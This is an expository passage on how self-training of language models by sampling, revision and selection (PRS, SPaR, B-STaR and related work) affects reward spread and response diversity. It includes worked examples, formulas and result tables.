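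Copying a better teacher can also make a student worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of self-distillation objectives, moving the student toward a teacher with a higher average reward doesn't always raise the student's average reward. One reason is that these objectives ignore how early word choices affect the situations the student faces later. The paper proposes another objective, DistIL, which trains the student to predict the teacher's choices in situations the student itself reached, and reports consistent improvements.

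A teacher with extra information can mislead a student that lacks it. Suppose half of the users who ask a certain question want a short answer and half want a long one. The teacher knows what each user wants and always gets a reward of 1. The student doesn't know, and gets 0.7 by writing a medium-length answer. If it copies the teacher instead, it writes a short answer half the time and a long one otherwise, so it matches the user's preference only half the time. If a mismatch gets a reward of 0, the student's average falls to 0.5. PRS avoids this particular problem by keeping the stated preference in the prompt in both terms that use its samples, so the policy never has to guess it.

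## What happens to the diversity of responses

Training a policy on selected responses makes some kinds of response more likely and the rest less likely. That is fine if the rest were bad, but a policy that answers every request for advice with the same sort of list has lost useful variety, even if each list is good. The reward model also has a narrower range of responses to score in the next round.

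### Four kinds of diversity

Research on sampling uses the word "diversity" for at least four things:

- reward spread, which is how much the scores of the responses to one prompt vary
- variety within a prompt, which is how much those responses differ in wording or content
- variety across prompts, which is how much the responses selected for different prompts differ
- output variety, which is how much the trained policy's responses to a new prompt differ

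The standard deviation measures reward spread. For the other three, one can average the difference $d$ over all pairs of $n$ responses:

$$V = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

If $d$ is 1 when two responses take different approaches and 0 when they take the same one, $V$ is the share of pairs that differ. To compare wording, $d$ could instead be the share of words that appear in only one of the two responses, which can give a very different result. "The plane is safe" and "The plane is not safe" share four of their five words but contradict each other, while "Flying carries little risk" shares no words with the first sentence and agrees with it.

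The next table uses invented responses to two prompts, one about getting over a cold and one about learning to juggle. The number after each response is its reward. In set B, the first prompt asks for a list and the second for a joke.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses about colds | list 6, story 5, joke 5, essay 4 | list 3, list 5, list 7, list 9 |
| Responses about juggling | list 6, story 5, joke 5, essay 4 | joke 3, joke 5, joke 7, joke 9 |
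| Standard deviation of rewards for each prompt | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Pairs of responses to one prompt that differ | 100% | 0% |
| Pairs of top responses to different prompts that differ | 0% | 100% |
| Pairs of the trained policy's responses that differ | 0% | 50% |

In Set A, the responses to each prompt vary, but a list wins for both prompts, so a policy trained on the winners learns to write only lists. The winners in Set B are a list and a joke, even though the responses to each prompt are all of the same kind. The last row assumes that the trained policy copies the proportions in its training data and that the user states no preference.

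### What a wider spread of rewards means

Ye and Ng measured only the spread of rewards, and neither version of their paper reports how much the responses varied in wording or content. With 128 responses per prompt, half of them revisions, the rewards from PRS had a higher mean and variance than those from plain or preference-conditioned sampling. Ye and Ng took this as a sign of broader exploration.

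The variance could have risen without any new content. PRS mixes two groups of responses, and if drafts have mean reward $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and revisions have $\mu_1$ and $s_1$, the variance of an equal mixture is

$$\frac{s_0^2 + s_1^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{4}$$

Suppose draft scores and revision scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and revisions score one point higher on average. The variance of the combined scores is then 1.25 instead of 1, even if every revision makes the same points as its draft in the same order, only more thoroughly. Failed revisions also raise the variance. If some revisions ruin the draft, so that revisions have a standard deviation of 1.5 and score no better than drafts on average, the variance is 1.63.

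A wide spread of scores is still useful for best-of-N, which benefits from unusually high scores whatever their cause, but it isn't evidence that the policy's responses used more approaches.

### Eight revisions of one draft

PRS should produce less varied content than independent drafts because half of the responses in PRS(8, 8) are revisions of a single draft. Suppose a policy chooses at random among four equally likely approaches, the reward doesn't depend on the approach, and a revision always keeps the approach of its draft. Then 75% of pairs of responses would differ in approach with 16 independent drafts, compared with 52.5% with PRS(8, 8).

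PRS would still find most of the common approaches, since eight drafts include an average of 3.6 of the four, but it is more likely to miss rare ones. An approach that appears in 5% of the policy's responses has a 56% chance of appearing among 16 drafts and a 34% chance among eight. A revision could introduce it later, but only by departing from the draft, and the section on dividing samples described how often models copy an earlier answer instead.

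In the first version of their paper, Ye and Ng described PRS as a greedy algorithm because it picks the highest-scoring response and keeps refining it. They also tried a third layer, but some policies, including WizardLM-13B and Xwin-LM-13B, gained little or nothing from it. They suggested that these models have a limited ability to keep improving their own responses. Another possibility is that the search had already narrowed to one approach, leaving little to change. Comparing the content of the second and third layers would help distinguish these explanations.

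Revising more than one draft would preserve more approaches. If the policy revised the two best drafts four times each, 62.5% of pairs would differ in approach. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, this would lower the expected reward of the best revision by only about 0.1 standard deviations. That loss seems acceptable when the reward model is unreliable, because an overrated draft would affect four revisions instead of eight.

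### Having other models revise

A different model may change a draft in ways that the model that wrote it wouldn't. In TOA, which searches over responses from several models, Ye and colleagues looked at the refinement path that led to the highest reward for each prompt. The same model seldom appeared twice in a row on these paths, and they concluded that refining with different models usually gives better results.

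This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with five models chosen at random, a model would follow itself only 20% of the time. The share has to be well below 20% to mean much. They also report that the 20 most common paths made up a small fraction of all paths, and take this to show that many refinement strategies work. But five models can form 625 different paths of length four, so the 20 most common would be a small fraction even if the order of the models made no difference.

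The variety that extra models add does not always help. On mathematics problems, a combination of four small models did no better than the two strongest, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Ye and colleagues infer that the models in a combination need to perform at a fairly similar level. If so, extra models help most when they are about as good as the others but make different mistakes.

### Pairs that should be alike

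Variety among responses to the same prompt can be unhelpful when the responses are used for DPO. Cheng and colleagues wanted the preferred and rejected responses to differ only in whether they followed the instruction. They therefore had a strong language model correct failed responses with as few changes as possible, and trained SPaR's refiner on these corrections.

Cheng and colleagues did, however, try to increase variety across prompts. They filtered the prompts from ten million conversations by length, keywords and self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with the others in its set, which left about 50,000 prompts. A language model then added constraints, following a taxonomy meant to balance the types, because models tend to heavily overuse a few types when they invent constraints on their own. The ideal training set for this purpose has nearly identical responses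 within each pair but varies widely from one pair to the next.

Such pairs might preserve variety in the trained policy. Supervised fine-tuning on a corrected story about Little Red Riding Hood makes the whole story more likely, while DPO on the corrected and uncorrected versions mainly affects the ending, where they differ, and should leave the policy freer to tell other stories. This is only a prediction from the loss function, and Cheng and colleagues' main results don't include a measure of how varied the trained policy's responses were. They did find that SPaR maintained or improved scores on tests of mathematics, trivia, general knowledge and programming, so the narrow differences within pairs don't seem to have harmed other abilities.

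### Repeated rounds of selection

Even a slight preference in the reward model can remove variety if training applies it repeatedly. Suppose a policy writes lists and stories equally often, and each round of selection and training doubles the odds of a list. Over three rounds, the share of lists rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. The chance that two responses differ in format falls from 50% to 44%, 32% and then 20%, even though the stories may have been almost as good as the lists.

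The best measurements come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds on its own solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per problem and trained on those with the correct final answer. To measure variety, they calculated what share of the equations in the correct solutions were unique. This share fell sharply over the nine rounds.

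They also measured Pass@K-S, which is how often at least S of K attempts are both correct and different from one another. When S is 1, this is the chance of solving the problem in K attempts. The table gives the results on MATH in percent. The baseline was trained on the dataset's own solutions, and the process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as checking the final answer.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | At least one correct in 32 | At least four different correct in 32 |
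|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| Own solutions, correct answer only | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Own solutions, with process reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

Training on correct solutions improved the model's first attempt by 6 points but lowered its chance of finding any correct answer in 32 attempts by 3.6 points. The model also became more likely to find four different correct solutions, so the loss seems to have been on the hardest problems, which the baseline solved only occasionally. All the MATH scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 problems and a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 3.6-point drop could therefore be partly noise, though the number of unique equations also fell.

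Selecting with the process reward model preserved the variety of equations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the final answer leads to solutions that all follow similar reasoning, while scoring each step favors good solutions of different kinds. They don't test this explanation directly, but the result suggests that selection doesn't always reduce diversity and that any loss depends on what the selector rewards.

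Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found a similar pattern with three training methods: repeated SFT on correct answers, repeated DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and alternating between the two. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions, mathematics and programming. Accuracy on the first attempt generally rose for four or five rounds. With repeated SFT, Llama-2-7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on grade-school mathematics. Meanwhile, the models' solutions became less varied, and the models did worse on problems unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues call this self-improvement reversal.

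Part of the decline may come from how they sampled. A temperature $T$ changes a token's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Wu and colleagues sampled at 0.75. If a model that chooses between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% learned to reproduce its samples exactly, the first word's probability would rise to 86% after one round and 96% after three, without any selection at all. That can't be the whole story, because Zeng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and still lost variety.

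### Did PRS lose variety in training?

Neither of these experiments included revision. Zeng and colleagues tested selection followed by SFT, and Wu and colleagues tested selection with SFT and DPO. Two other groups, Ye and Ng and Cheng and colleagues, trained on revisions, but neither reports how varied the resulting policies' responses were. Ye and colleagues mention earlier research in which continual training on a model's own text reduced linguistic diversity, but they report no such measurement for their own policies. It is therefore unclear whether training on revisions reduces variety faster or more slowly than training on the best independent samples.

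The PRS results provide some indirect evidence about diversity. In the first version of the paper, keeping the best of 16 responses after the three rounds of training raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.7% to 17.1%, so the trained policy's responses must still have varied a good deal in quality. Ye and Ng give no best-of-16 result for the starting policy, so it is unclear whether the responses varied as much as they did before training.

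Loss of variety might also help explain why training on plain samples stopped working after one round, which Ye and Ng attributed to the samples' low quality. Zeng and colleagues argue more generally that self-training stalls when a model stops producing new kinds of good solutions. The plain samples may have become too similar for the reward model to identify better ones. Preference-conditioned sampling used a different stated preference for each prompt and kept improving the policy for three rounds. Either greater variety or higher-quality samples could explain that continued improvement.

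### Keeping variety from one round to the next

Raising the temperature is the most direct way to increase diversity. In the example with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1.1 changes them to 78% and 22%. The effect is small for one token, but over a long response it adds up to more variety and more mistakes. Ye and Ng used temperature sampling but don't report the temperature, so it's hard to tell whether PRS could have produced more varied responses of the same quality.

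B-STaR, the method in the last row of the table, adjusts the temperature and the reward threshold in every round. It tries different settings on 600 training problems and picks the ones with the highest average balance score:

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of solutions selected for a problem, $n'$ is how many of those are correct and different from one another, and $n^*$ is the number wanted. If $n^*$ is 4, selecting two different correct solutions scores 0.5, because there are too few. Selecting 64 solutions, 16 of them correct, scores 0.25, because most are wrong. Selecting five solutions, four of them correct, scores 0.8.

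The method set the temperature to 0.5 in the first round, when the model still made many mistakes, and to 1.1 by the fifth. The model's chance of solving a problem in 32 attempts was 4.6 points higher than with the same reward and fixed settings. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by the same amount, so the extra variety didn't reduce accuracy here. Adjusting only the temperature raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, and adjusting only the threshold raised it by 1.4.

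The balance score requires a way to recognize correct solutions, and open-ended requests don't have one. A developer using PRS could instead count responses that exceed a reward threshold and differ in approach, but would then depend on the reward model to judge quality and on some other judge to decide whether the approaches differ.

Stated preferences offer variety in another way, because a user who dislikes one response can ask for a different kind. The PRS policy wrote much longer responses when asked to be thorough than when asked to be concise, so training had not reduced it to a single style. But preferences can add variety to the training set only if they differ from one another, and nearly all of Ye and Ng's printed examples ask for concise responses. A developer could filter the preferences by self-BLEU, as Cheng and colleagues did with their prompts, before generating responses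 to them.
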